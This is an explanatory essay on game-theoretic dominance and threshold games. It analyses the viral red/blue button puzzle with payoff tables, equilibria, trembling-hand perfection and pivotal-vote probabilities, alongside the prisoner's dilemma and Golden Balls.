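# Is the dominant choice the rational one? Threshold games with a safe option and a risky option

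## Threshold games and the argument from dominance

In game theory, a *threshold game* is one in which a group result happens only if at least a set number of players choose a given option. A majority vote is one example. In many threshold games, each player has a *safe option*, whose result for that player does not depend on the group reaching the threshold, and a *risky option*, which leaves the player worse off if the group falls short. One such puzzle spread on social media. In the wording reproduced in Open Forum's *Them or us?*, everyone on earth privately presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody survives, but otherwise only those who pressed red survive.

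According to the argument from dominance, if the safe option in a threshold game is never worse than the risky one and sometimes better, a rational person takes it without having to guess what others will do. Many people find this hard to accept, especially when they expect most others to take the risk.

Reasoning of this sort is much older than game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with an example from the Battle of Delium, which Socrates recalls in two of Plato's dialogues, though the strategic reading of it is probably anachronistic. A soldier waits in line for the enemy. If the defence is going to hold, it will probably hold without him, and by staying he risks death or a wound for nothing. If it is going to break, staying is even more dangerous and just as pointless. So he seems better off running in either case. Every man beside him can reason the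 same way, and the army flees before the enemy has moved, which none of them wanted. This can happen even if they are all brave. For most of history armies dealt with the problem by executing deserters, which gave the soldier more to lose by running but left his reasoning intact.

### Players, payoffs and beliefs

Whether the soldier reasons well depends on details that are easier to see in a table than in a story. The *players* are the people who choose, and each has two or more *options*. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good a result is for one player, by that player's own standards. A *belief* about the others assigns a probability to each thing they might do.

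Take a voting game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Twenty-five people support a proposal, and it passes if 13 of them vote. Suppose that a win is worth 10 to each supporter and that the trip to the polls costs 1. One supporter's payoffs then look like this:

| | Fewer than 12 others vote | Exactly 12 others vote | More than 12 others vote |
|---|---|---|---|
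| Vote | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Staying home avoids the cost of voting, but it is not fully safe, because the result still matters to the supporter. In the middle column the supporter's choice is *pivotal*, meaning that it alone decides whether the group meets the threshold, and voting is better by 9. In the other two columns voting is worse by 1.

The *expected payoff* of an option is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the supporter assigns a probability of 0.2 to exactly 12 others voting, and 0.4 to each of the other two columns. Then the expected payoff is 5 for voting and 4 for staying home. In general, the advantage of voting is ten times the probability of being pivotal, minus 1, so voting has the higher expected payoff whenever that probability is above 0.1.

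An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. This game has two kinds. In one, nobody votes, and a lone voter would go to the trouble of voting without changing the result. In the other, exactly 13 people vote. Each of them is pivotal and so has reason to go, while each of the 12 at home already gets the win without voting.

The table also shows a gap in the soldier's reasoning. He considers the cases where the line will hold without him and where it will break even if he stays, but not the case where it will hold only if he stays. How much this omission matters depends on how likely that case is and how much he values victory. The case may be very unlikely in a large army, but dismissing it for that reason relies on probabilities, and the argument from dominance is supposed to work without them.

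### Strict and weak dominance

An option is *strictly dominant* if it is better for the chooser than every alternative, whatever the others do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Police hold two suspects, Ann and Bob, in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal. Whoever confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. In the table Ann's payoff comes first and Bob's second:

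| | Bob stays silent | Bob confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann confesses | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob stays silent, Ann gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Bob confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is therefore strictly dominant for her and, by symmetry, for him. Both confess and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only equilibrium.

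Ann can reach this conclusion without knowing Bob's payoffs or having a view about whether he is rational, but it assumes that the two play only once. In 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the Rand Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash objected that the experiment left open what would be rational in a single round.

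An option is *weakly dominant* if it is never worse than any alternative, and better than each in at least one case. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, takes an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly choose to split or to steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, they share it. If one steals and the other splits, the thief takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. Sarah's winnings are:

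| | Steven splits | Steven steals |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah splits | $50,000 | $0 |
| Sarah steals | $100,000 | $0 |

Stealing doubles Sarah's money if Steven splits and makes no difference if he steals. So if she only wants money for herself, stealing is weakly dominant. If Steven steals and Sarah splits, neither gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium even though Sarah's choice is weakly dominated. A strictly dominated option can never be part of an equilibrium, because whoever chose it would gain by switching.

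In the voting game, neither option is dominant in either sense, because of the middle column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version in which the voter knows so little about the likely turnout that staying home has the higher expected payoff whatever her estimate. It also calls this strict dominance, but that is a looser use of the term, because staying home is still worse than voting if exactly 12 others turn up.

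### The argument from dominance

With these definitions the case for the dominant option runs as follows.

1. The payoffs contain everything the chooser cares about.
2. The others' choices are independent of the chooser's own: that choice neither influences them nor is evidence about them.
3. One option is never worse for the chooser than any alternative, whatever the others do, and is sometimes better.

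Therefore that option is the rational choice.

The argument from dominance depends on its premise about payoffs, as *Golden Balls* shows. Suppose that Sarah prefers an even split to taking the whole prize and that, if she must go home with nothing, she would rather Steven got the money than nobody. Then splitting is better for her whether Steven splits or steals, so it is strictly dominant. The argument now recommends splitting instead of stealing, although the rules and the sums of money are the same. Bonanno says that assuming players are selfish and greedy is a common mistake, which even game theorists sometimes make. We can't read payoffs from a table of money or years in prison without knowing what the players want.

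The argument also relies on independence, though less obviously. Ann compares silence with confession while holding Bob's choice fixed. If she thought that Bob would do whatever she did, she would compare a payoff of 3 for silence with 1 for confession, and silence would be better (*Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015).

Given the other two premises, we can tell whether an option is never worse by reading the table. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not whether confessing beats silence by a little or a lot.

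### Why beliefs about the others drop out

Game theorists usually take a rational choice to be one with the highest expected payoff, given what the chooser believes. The three premises guarantee that a dominant option meets this standard. Call it *a*, and let *b* be any alternative. Write *c* for a combination of choices that the others might make, p(c) for the probability that the chooser gives it, and u(a, c) and u(b, c) for the chooser's payoffs. Then:

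expected payoff of *a* − expected payoff of *b* = the sum, over every *c*, of p(c) × [u(a, c) − u(b, c)]

Independence allows the same p(c) to appear in both averages. If *a* is strictly dominant, every term in square brackets is positive. The probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is positive, which makes the sum positive. A strictly dominant option therefore has the highest expected payoff under every belief. If *a* is only weakly dominant, no term in brackets is negative, so the sum cannot be negative and no belief makes *b* better. But the two options tie if the chooser gives zero probability to every case in which *a* does better, because the sum is then zero.

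The two tables differ in whether the gain from the dominant choice depends on what the other player does. If Ann thinks that Bob will stay silent with probability p, her expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from confessing and 3p from staying silent, so she gains 1 by confessing whatever p is. Sarah's expected gain from stealing is $50,000 times the probability that Steven splits. If she is certain that he will steal, she gains nothing by stealing, and on the money alone she may as well split.

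New information can remove a weakly dominant option's advantage in the same way. Once Sarah learns that Steven has stolen, she can rule out the only case in which stealing was better. A strictly dominant option remains strictly dominant whatever a player learns about the others' choices, because it is better in every case, including those still possible.

The argument for choosing a weakly dominant option needs an added rule that a rational person never gives probability zero to something that could happen. The weakly dominant option then always has a higher expected payoff, though perhaps only slightly. Bonanno holds that a player ought to choose a dominant option of either sort. His reason is stronger for strict dominance, where any other choice guarantees a worse result, than for weak dominance, where he can say only that no other choice could do better.

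### Expecting others to choose differently

The proof holds whatever the chooser believes about the others, so the expectation that most people will take the risk cannot defeat the argument by itself, however well founded it is. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show that the payoffs leave out something the chooser cares about, that the chooser's decision is linked to everyone else's, or that the supposedly dominant option does worse in some case.

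Or the objector can accept all three premises and dispute what rationality requires. The proof assumes that a rational person picks the best option for herself while taking the others' behaviour as given. On this assumption, as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker puts it in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other agents' acts are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". Not everyone thinks of group decisions this way. One of the two main philosophical questions in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* is whether it is intuitively rational to choose as the theory prescribes.

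The phrase "others will choose differently" can also mean two things, and people who argue about threshold games often shift between them. Someone inclined to play safe may expect a majority to choose the risky option, while someone inclined to take the risk may expect a majority to choose the safe one. Similarly, a voter who expects low turnout thinks her vote is futile, and one who expects high turnout thinks it is unnecessary. Both may stay home, but what they would risk by voting can be quite different.

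Suppose that the risky option carries a loss only if the group misses the threshold, and that everyone shares equally in a success. If the chooser expects a large majority to play safe, taking the risk will very probably lose her the full amount and achieve nothing, so the case for playing safe is strongest. If she expects a large majority to take the risk, she is very unlikely to lose anything, and the two options have almost the same expected payoff. Almost any consideration missing from the payoffs could then tip the balance. The expected majority removes most of her reason against joining it but gives her no reason to join, since her own choice is very unlikely to be pivotal.

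The red and blue buttons test how much weak dominance settles when only one's own survival counts. Once other people's lives matter too, the same case tests whether the payoffs were complete. Polls about the buttons are evidence of which payoffs and expectations people bring to the choice. The case of two identical reasoners tests whether their choices are independent. The paid laboratory games and the stag hunt test whether the safe option is never worse. The case of two people with one button each tests whether a rational person asks what is best for herself or what the group should do. Street protests test the payoffs again, since the value of marching may change with the size of the crowd.

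## The red and blue buttons when each person cares only about surviving

### Where the puzzle came from

The earliest known version of the button puzzle is a Reddit poll from April 20, 2023, according to Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*. It reached a much larger audience on August 13, when the Twitter user lisatomic5 posted a poll about pills and credited the question to a 12-year-old. Respondents chose a red or a blue pill. If more than half chose blue, everyone lived. Otherwise, only those who chose red lived.

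On April 24, 2026, Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, posted a version with buttons in which everyone in the world votes in private. The YouTuber MrBeast repeated it almost word for word four days later. Most people who answered these polls chose blue, though the stakes were hypothetical.

The 2026 wording covers what happens if more or less than 50% press blue, but not an exact tie. In the pill version, "if not" means a tie goes to red. The gap hardly matters among eight billion voters, but it matters a great deal with two, because they tie whenever one presses red and the other blue. If a tie counts as a failure, the blue presser dies, and if it counts as a success, nobody can die and there is no puzzle. An odd number of players avoids the problem.

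### The choice among seven people

Suppose that seven people play, that their choices are independent, and that each cares only about their own survival. Blue then needs at least four presses. What happens to any one chooser depends on how many of the other six press blue:

| Others who press blue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser presses red | lives | lives | lives | lives | lives | lives | lives |
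| Chooser presses blue | dies | dies | dies | lives | lives | lives | lives |

Red is the safe option and blue the risky one. Red is better if at most two others press blue. If three or more do, the chooser lives either way. So red is weakly but not strictly dominant.

If exactly three others press blue, the chooser is pivotal, because those three survive only if she presses blue too. In the voting game, a supporter had a reason to vote only when she was pivotal. Here, even a pivotal chooser has no reason to press blue if she cares only about surviving, because she survives either way.

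A self-interested chooser does no worse by pressing red, even if she knows that her press will decide the vote. People who argue for red often dismiss this pivotal case as too unlikely to matter, but she doesn't need that point about probability. Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, draws a table with columns only for a blue minority and a blue majority, and calls a deciding press a near statistical impossibility among eight billion people.

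Much of the published case for red restates the table more vividly. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, compares the buttons to two paths through a jungle, one safe and one with quicksand. Those who take the quicksand path may die unless enough people give up the safe path to rescue them. Pirate Wires (2026) rewrites the rules so that nothing happens to anyone who presses red, while anyone who presses blue dies unless more than half do the same. In a forum thread from the week of the pill poll, *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), one comparison is a human blender that jams if at least half of the people walk into it. In another, the survivors of a plane crash all have life vests, and someone proposes turning the vests into a raft.

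The rewritten rules and the blender give the chooser the same results as the buttons, except in how they treat a tie. They could easily change how many people she expects to choose blue, and polls with different wordings test this. But red is dominant for a self-interested chooser whatever she expects.

### Which combinations are equilibria

Seven people with two buttons each can produce 128 combinations of choices. Red pressers never gain by changing alone, since they already live. Blue pressers gain only if they are about to die. Checking for equilibria therefore amounts to checking whether anyone dies:

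| People who press blue | Combinations | Deaths | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 21 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 35 | 3 | no |
| 4 | 35 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 21 | 0 | yes |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | yes |

Everyone presses red in one of the 65 equilibria, and a majority presses blue in the other 64. If players may also choose at random, the only further equilibria are those in which at least four people are certain to press blue and at least one of the others chooses at random.

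Open Forum's article therefore wrongly describes red as leading to "the Nash equilibrium". All-red is only one of many equilibria, and no single button can be one, because an equilibrium is a combination of everyone's choices. The 2023 forum thread is more accurate. It counts all-red and all-blue as equilibria and adds that only all-red is stable, but it omits the equilibria in which a mixed group has a blue majority.

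All-red is the stable outcome in a precise sense. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, a survey of the field, van Damme (2002) calls an equilibrium *strict* if each player's choice is the only best reply to the others' choices. All-red is strict, because anyone who switched alone would die. No blue majority is strict, because every blue presser could switch to red and still live. If all seven players press blue, three can switch without harming anybody, but if a fourth switches, the remaining three die.

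### What survives small mistakes

If every blue presser would do just as well with red, it seems odd to expect rational people to settle on a blue majority. Game theorists often make this suspicion precise using what is now called *trembling-hand perfection*, which Reinhard Selten introduced in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). Van Damme explains that it treats complete rationality as the limit of incomplete rationality. Each player intends to make a particular choice but, with some small probability, suffers a moment of "insanity" and may do anything. The concept keeps only the equilibria that remain as these probabilities shrink towards zero.

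In a game like this one, where everyone chooses once and at the same time, the test starts from an equilibrium, gives every player a small chance of pressing the wrong button, and then shrinks those chances toward zero. The equilibrium is perfect if, for at least one pattern of shrinking mistakes, each player's intended choice remains a best reply at every step.

Take the equilibrium in which all seven press blue, and suppose that each person presses red by mistake 1% of the time. Someone who presses blue dies if at least four of the other six slip, which has a chance of about one in seven million. Red carries no risk, so it is slightly better. This holds for any chance of a mistake above zero, so blue is never a best reply and all-blue fails the test.

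Every other blue majority fails for the same reason, some by a much wider margin. If exactly four people intend to press blue and everyone slips 1% of the time, each of the four has about a 3% chance of dying. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't distinguish between a 3% risk and one in seven million, since it depends only on whether red is better.

Everyone pressing red is a perfect equilibrium. If everybody intends to press red and a few people slip, red is still the best reply for each person, whatever the pattern of mistakes. This is an instance of a general theorem of Selten's, which van Damme reports, that a perfect equilibrium in games of this form never includes a weakly dominated option.

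All-red can pass this test even though mistakes kill people. Someone who presses blue by mistake when the others press red will die, but the others still survive and have no reason to change their choice. A group that wanted to protect its members from their own mistakes might prefer another plan. That question belongs with the case of two people with one button each.

### Assuming that everyone avoids blue

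Even if blue is weakly dominated for everyone and everyone is rational, it doesn't follow that everyone knows nobody will press it. A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, studied two-player games under the assumption that it is common knowledge that both players avoid weakly dominated options, and in some games this assumption contradicts itself.

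The reason is that the two parts of the assumption conflict. A player avoids a weakly dominated option because she can't be sure what the other player will do, but common knowledge makes her sure of at least some of it. *Golden Balls* has a mild form of the problem. If Sarah and Steven each know that the other will avoid the weakly dominated option, and so will steal, neither gains anything by stealing.

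In one of Samuelson's examples the reasoning never settles. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, with Ann's payoff first:

| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Ann goes down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Up is weakly dominant for Ann, since it is better than down if Bob goes right and equally good if he goes left. Suppose that she goes up for this reason and Bob knows it, so he goes left. But if Ann knows that Bob will go left, she no longer has grounds to rule out down. Bob then can't rule out right, since it is his best choice if she goes down. Because Bob might go right, Ann has a reason to go up, and the argument starts again.

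The buttons do not have this problem. If the chooser knows that the other six will press red, pressing blue would kill her, so she has a stronger reason to press red than before. Samuelson proves that in two-player games a strict equilibrium never contradicts the assumption, and the same reasoning applies when all seven people press red. That is also the only outcome consistent with the assumption. Blue would be certain to be safe only if the chooser could rule out red for at least three others, and a rule against weakly dominated options never rules out red.

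We still need a reason to make the assumption at all. If it is common knowledge only that everyone chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, both buttons remain possible or, in van Damme's term, *rationalizable*. Someone who is certain that at least three others will press blue loses nothing by pressing it too, and those others could be equally certain about everybody else. To conclude that rational people press red, we again need the rule against giving probability zero to something that could happen.

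Samuelson suspects that common knowledge is the assumption to reconsider, since avoiding weakly dominated options is intuitively appealing and many of the arguments from common knowledge are not. Cubitt and Sugden later proposed a procedure for solving games that avoids the problems of repeatedly deleting weakly dominated options but still deletes more than just the strictly dominated ones. A self-interested person choosing a button needs none of this, because she only has to compare the two rows of her own table once, without working out what the others would conclude from theirs.

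### Expecting most people to press blue

A chooser who has seen the polls may well expect a blue majority. Let V be the value she places on her own life, and count death as zero. Pressing red is worth V for certain. Pressing blue is worth V multiplied by the probability that enough others press it. The difference is:

expected payoff of red − expected payoff of blue = V × the probability that fewer than three others press blue

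So the advantage of red is the value of her life multiplied by the chance that blue fails. An expected majority makes this smaller, and only complete certainty makes it zero. Suppose that each of the other six presses blue with the same probability, independently of the rest. Then her risk is:

| Chance that each other person presses blue | Chance that a blue presser dies |
|---|---|
| 50% | 34% |
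| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.13% |
| 99% | about 1 in 7 million |

Someone who expects six in ten people to press blue expects a blue majority and would still be taking an 18% risk of death.

If eight billion people each had an independent 60% chance of pressing blue, a blue majority would be practically certain. But the chooser has only an estimate of that chance, perhaps from online polls in which nobody risked anything, and Pirate Wires doubts that most of the world would press blue if the threat were real. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true share is below half, blue carries a 5% risk for her. Adding voters doesn't reduce this risk, because it comes from her doubt about what people in general would do and has little to do with luck in the count.

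Changing the threshold also changes the risk of pressing blue, but not which option is dominant. One contributor to the forum thread argued that even a committed red presser would concede the case for blue if blue pressers survived whenever there were at least two of them. In the seven-person game, with each of the others 60% likely to press blue, that rule lowers the risk from 18% to 0.4%. If blue had to be unanimous, the risk would be 95%. But even a 0.4% risk brings no benefit to someone who cares only about surviving, so red is weakly dominant at every threshold from two to seven.

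The advantage of red can become very small. Suppose the chooser would pay up to $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If she thinks blue has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the advantage of red is worth only $10 to her, though someone who cares only about surviving still has no reason to press blue. Another contributor to the thread was puzzled that people who said they were certain blue would win did not press red just in case. For someone who cares only about surviving, that certainty makes the two buttons equal, so something else must have drawn them to blue.

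### "If everyone pressed red, nobody would die"

The most popular argument for red is about everyone's safety, not only the chooser's. According to this argument, all rational people press red, so nobody dies, and anyone who presses blue creates an unnecessary danger. "If everybody presses the red button, everybody lives," Soave writes. Pirate Wires and Kreuder make the same observation, and so does one of the viral posts reproduced by Know Your Meme, which proposes that everyone press red and go home.

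Soave develops this argument furthest. Red buttons are unlimited, so one person's safety doesn't use up another's. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the group loses nothing when each person does what is best for themselves. The blue pressers are then the ones who impose on others, since they put themselves in danger and count on enough people to join them.

The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma is real, since all-red gives each self-interested player their best possible result. Soave's further claim that individual incentives are "perfectly in line with the common good" is harder to accept. If three of the seven press blue, a fourth blue press would save them, but a purely self-interested player gains nothing by making it and so has no reason to save them.

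Nobody would die if everyone pressed red or if a majority pressed blue, so the safety of a unanimous red vote doesn't by itself favour red. Saving everyone requires either just over half of people to press blue or all of them to press red. Among eight billion people, if one in a thousand pressed blue and the rest pressed red, eight million would die.

The true statement implies that nobody will in fact die only if we assume a good deal about other people. Each of them must care only about surviving, or at least have payoffs that make red the better button. Each must also have some doubt about a blue majority, since someone certain of one can rationally press blue. And everyone who votes must understand the rules, reason in this way and press the button they mean to press. Pirate Wires reports Urban's clarification that even toddlers vote, alone and without help. Kreuder, who thinks red is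 the rational choice from a self-interested point of view, calls it virtually certain that some people will press blue. Soave says that red harms nobody "providing other people also made the rational choice".

If the condition fails, the argument that nobody will die also fails, but the self-interested case for red still holds. The chooser survives by pressing red even if the others are confused or too young to understand the choice, so she doesn't need to predict what they will do. The claim that everyone will press red addresses a different worry, that she might contribute to someone else's death by pressing red. A person who cares only about her own survival doesn't have that worry, and the seven-person table leaves out part of what is at stake for anyone who does.

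## The same buttons when people also value other lives

Suppose that the chooser among the seven wants as few people as possible to die and counts her own life the same as anybody else's. The table she needs shows how many people die in each case, including her:

| Others who press blue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths if she presses red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
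| Deaths if she presses blue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If at most two others press blue, they die whatever she does, and pressing blue would only kill her too. If exactly three others press blue, she can save all three by pressing blue, and she survives as well. So if she values their lives, red is no longer dominant, but blue isn't dominant either. In a vote of eight billion people, a deciding blue vote would save nearly half of humanity.

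She doesn't have to be impartial for this to happen. When exactly three others press blue, she lives whichever button she presses, so even slight concern for them makes blue better in that case. Pirate Wires argues for red but makes an exception for someone whose deciding vote would save a person they love.

It doesn't follow that she should press blue. In the forum thread *To blue or not to blue?*, one contributor criticizes a popular argument for pressing blue: everyone survives only if most people press blue or all press red, and somebody will probably press blue, so we ought to press blue. The contributor points out that at least one premise is missing. We also need to know how likely her pressing blue is to save anyone and how likely it is to kill her.

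### Lives saved against the risk of dying

Let n be the number of other voters, and let n be even, so that the whole group cannot tie. Count the chooser's own life as 1 and each other life as *a*. An impartial chooser has *a* = 1, and someone who cares only about surviving has *a* = 0. If more than n/2 others press blue, everyone lives whichever button she presses. If exactly n/2 do, her blue press saves them. If fewer do, they die anyway, and she dies with them if she pressed blue. So blue has the higher expected payoff if:

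*a* × (n/2) × P(exactly n/2 others press blue) > P(fewer than n/2 others press blue)

Without the *a*, the left side is the number of other people she saves on average. The right side is her chance of dying. Dividing the lives saved by the risk gives a cutoff, the number of other lives that her own must outweigh before red is better. For seven people who choose independently, the figures are:

| Chance that each other person presses blue | Others saved on average | Risk to a blue presser | Red is better if her life outweighs more than |
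|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 74% | 0.75 others |
| 40% | 0.83 | 54% | 1.5 others |
| 50% | 0.94 | 34% | 2.7 others |
| 60% | 0.83 | 18% | 4.6 others |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.13% | 34 others |

An impartial chooser presses blue in every row except the top one. She presses blue even in the 40% row, where she is more likely to die than not, because the group is so small that she has a 28% chance of saving three people.

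Concern for others also changes which equilibria survive small mistakes. Suppose again that all seven players intend to press blue and that each slips 1% of the time. A player who presses blue saves three people if exactly three of the others slip, and dies if four or more do. The first case is about 130 times as likely as the second, so blue is better unless she values her own life more than about 390 times as much as another player's. That number rises as slips become rarer, so all-blue is now a perfect equilibrium if every player gives the others' lives any weight. All-red is still perfect too, so the test that eliminated every blue majority for self-interested players now allows both.

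### Why the number of voters cancels out

With eight billion voters, we can draw the chooser's belief about the share of humanity that will press blue as a curve from 0% to 100%. The total area under the curve is 1, and the area over any range is the chooser's probability that the true share lies in that range. We write f(1/2) for the curve's height at one half.

The possible shares are 1/n apart. The probability of an exact split is therefore roughly the area of a strip 1/n wide and f(1/2) high, which is f(1/2)/n. A reader gives the same formula in a comment on Gelman (2024), *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. Since a pivotal press saves n/2 people, the number of others she saves on average is:

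(n/2) × f(1/2)/n = f(1/2)/2

The population size *n* cancels out because doubling it halves her chance of being pivotal and doubles the number of people she would save. Blue is better if *a* × f(1/2)/2 is greater than the probability that less than half of people press blue. The formula ignores random variation in the count, but among eight billion voters this typically moves the share pressing blue by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

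Suppose a chooser thinks the blue share is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%. The probability density is then 1/0.5 = 2 across that range, so among eight billion people her chance of being pivotal is 2 in eight billion, or one in four billion. If she is pivotal, pressing blue saves four billion people. On average, then, pressing blue saves one other life at a 50% risk to her own. Blue is better unless she values her own life more than two strangers' lives.

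A chooser who trusts the polls somewhat more might have a bell-shaped belief centred on 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The 50% threshold is two standard deviations below the centre, where the curve's height is 1.08. She saves 0.54 lives on average and has a 2.3% chance of dying. If she is more pessimistic and centres the same curve on 40%, the threshold is just as far from the centre, so she still saves 0.54 lives on average, but her chance of dying is 97.7%.

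| Belief about the blue share | Others saved on average | Risk to a blue presser | Red is better if her life outweighs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat from 25% to 75% | 1 | 50% | 2 strangers |
| Bell curve centred on 60% | 0.54 | 2.3% | 24 strangers |
| Bell curve centred on 40% | 0.54 | 97.7% | 0.55 strangers |

With the pessimistic belief, even an impartial chooser presses red, because pressing blue would lose nearly one life on average to save about half of one. But she doesn't need to expect a blue majority to press blue. If her belief is centred on a 42% blue share, she gives blue only about a 5% chance of winning, but pressing blue saves 1.1 lives on average and loses 0.95.

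### Expecting a blue majority

An expected blue majority only weakened the case for red for a purely self-interested chooser, but it can make blue the better choice for an impartial one. Suppose she thinks an exact split is at least as likely as any particular smaller number of blue presses. That is reasonable if she expects a blue majority and her belief has a single peak, since the even split is then closer to the peak than any smaller number. There are n/2 smaller numbers, from zero to n/2 − 1. If she presses blue, the chance that blue fails and she dies is therefore at most n/2 times the chance of an exact split, and that product is the number of other people she saves on average. So pressing blue never raises the expected number of deaths, however many people vote.

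Toby Ord uses the same reasoning to show that a single vote can't have much less than a one-in-n chance of deciding an election that is not a foregone conclusion. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020) adds the assumption that when the favourite fails to win, there is at least an even chance that the margin is within ten percentage points. If red has a probability u of an upset win, the chance of an exact split is then at least 10u/n. Pressing blue saves at least 5u lives on average and gives the chooser a probability u of dying, so blue is better unless the chooser's own life outweighs at least five strangers' lives.

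Barnett supports the assumption with United States Senate races from 2010 to 2018, in which polling favourites who lost came within ten points about 92% of the time. Nobody has a comparable record for the buttons. A belief based on hypothetical polls could be wrong by far more than ten points. The flat belief from 25% to 75% already breaks the assumption, so its cutoff is two rather than five.

The assumption of a single peak is also open to doubt. Barnett himself gives an example of a belief with two peaks, in which a voter sees polls at 55% and 45% and suspects that one of them is a fraud. Someone might similarly think that people facing the real buttons would either band together or panic. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to a blue share of around 70% and a 20% chance to a share of around 30%, each with a spread of 5 points. She expects a blue majority but thinks a close vote is extremely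 unlikely. Pressing blue then saves about one-thousandth of a life on average and carries a 20% risk of death. Red is better unless she values a stranger's life at least about 150 times as much as her own.

So to tell which button is better, an impartial chooser has to consider both the chance that blue wins and how likely a near-tie is compared with a clear defeat.

### How not to estimate the chance of a tie

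Some well-known calculations make a decisive vote look almost impossible. The philosopher Jason Brennan describes an election with 122,293,322 voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting the better candidate, whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one vote is then about $4.77 × 10^−2650. Barnett points out that if each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the expected value is more than a million dollars.

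The problem is the assumption that we know each voter's chance exactly and that all of them choose independently. Under that assumption, with so many voters, the result is almost certain in advance, and a candidate polling at 49.5% has almost no chance of winning. Real forecasts are far less accurate. Barnett instead uses one divided by the number of voters as the chance of deciding the result, and estimates that the vote in Brennan's example is worth about $135.

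The same assumption gives bizarre answers about the buttons. If each of eight billion people has exactly a 60% chance of pressing blue, the chance of an exact split has about 71 million zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. That chance still matters, because the chance that blue fails is only about twice as large. Blue is therefore better unless the chooser values her own life above those of about two billion strangers. If each person's chance is exactly 40%, she is almost certain to die if she presses blue, and red is better by a margin just as extreme. No one has beliefs about humanity precise enough to justify assuming exactly 60% or exactly 40%.

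In *On the probability of being decisive*, Brennan (2012) notes that most papers derive this probability from theory, while Gelman and his co-authors estimate it statistically. Brennan complains that they don't explain where the theoretical papers go wrong. Barnett's criticism of the fixed chances provides that explanation.

A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used state polls to estimate that an average American voter had a one in 60 million chance of deciding it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about one in 10 million. Under the flat belief, a button presser's chance of being decisive is far smaller, at one in four billion, but she would affect far more people. If we multiply each chance by the number of people affected, the average voter changes the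 government for five people on average, given a population of about 300 million, and the button presser saves one life on average.

The two cases differ more in what a person gives up by acting. Voting takes an hour or so, while pressing the risky button means risking death. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) conclude that people with both selfish and social preferences can rationally vote in large elections because the social preferences dominate. As the electorate grows, each voter's chance of being decisive falls, and the expected selfish benefit of voting falls with it. The expected social benefit holds up because more people would share in it. With the buttons, the selfish consideration is the risk of dying, which doesn't shrink as more people take part, so concern for others can't outweigh it simply because the population is large.

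### How much one's own life may count

A supporter of red can describe the flat belief in a way that makes blue look foolish. Red wins half the time, and when it does, about three billion people on average have pressed blue, so the expected number of deaths among other people is 1.5 billion. By pressing blue, the chooser takes a 50% chance of dying to lower that number to 1,499,999,999.

The arithmetic is correct, but she can do nothing about most of those deaths, so they shouldn't affect her choice. Pressing blue instead of red prevents one expected death among the others and adds half an expected death of her own, so it lowers the total. To conclude that red is better, she must either value her life more than two strangers' lives or deny that a one-in-four-billion chance of saving four billion people is worth as much as saving one person for certain.

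Giving extra weight to one's own life is the easier of these to defend. Few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to save one stranger, and ordinary morality doesn't demand it, so under the flat belief most people have good reason to press red. With the bell curve centred on 60%, the equivalent offer is a one-in-24 risk of death to save a stranger. Some people would take that risk, but many wouldn't. If the chooser also allows a 5% chance that the polls are badly misleading and the true share is around 30%, the cutoff drops from 24 strangers to about seven.

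Her death would also hurt her family and friends, but the people she might save have families too. Counting this grief makes each death worse by roughly the same proportion, so it gives her more reason to press red only to the extent that she cares more about her own family than about other people's.

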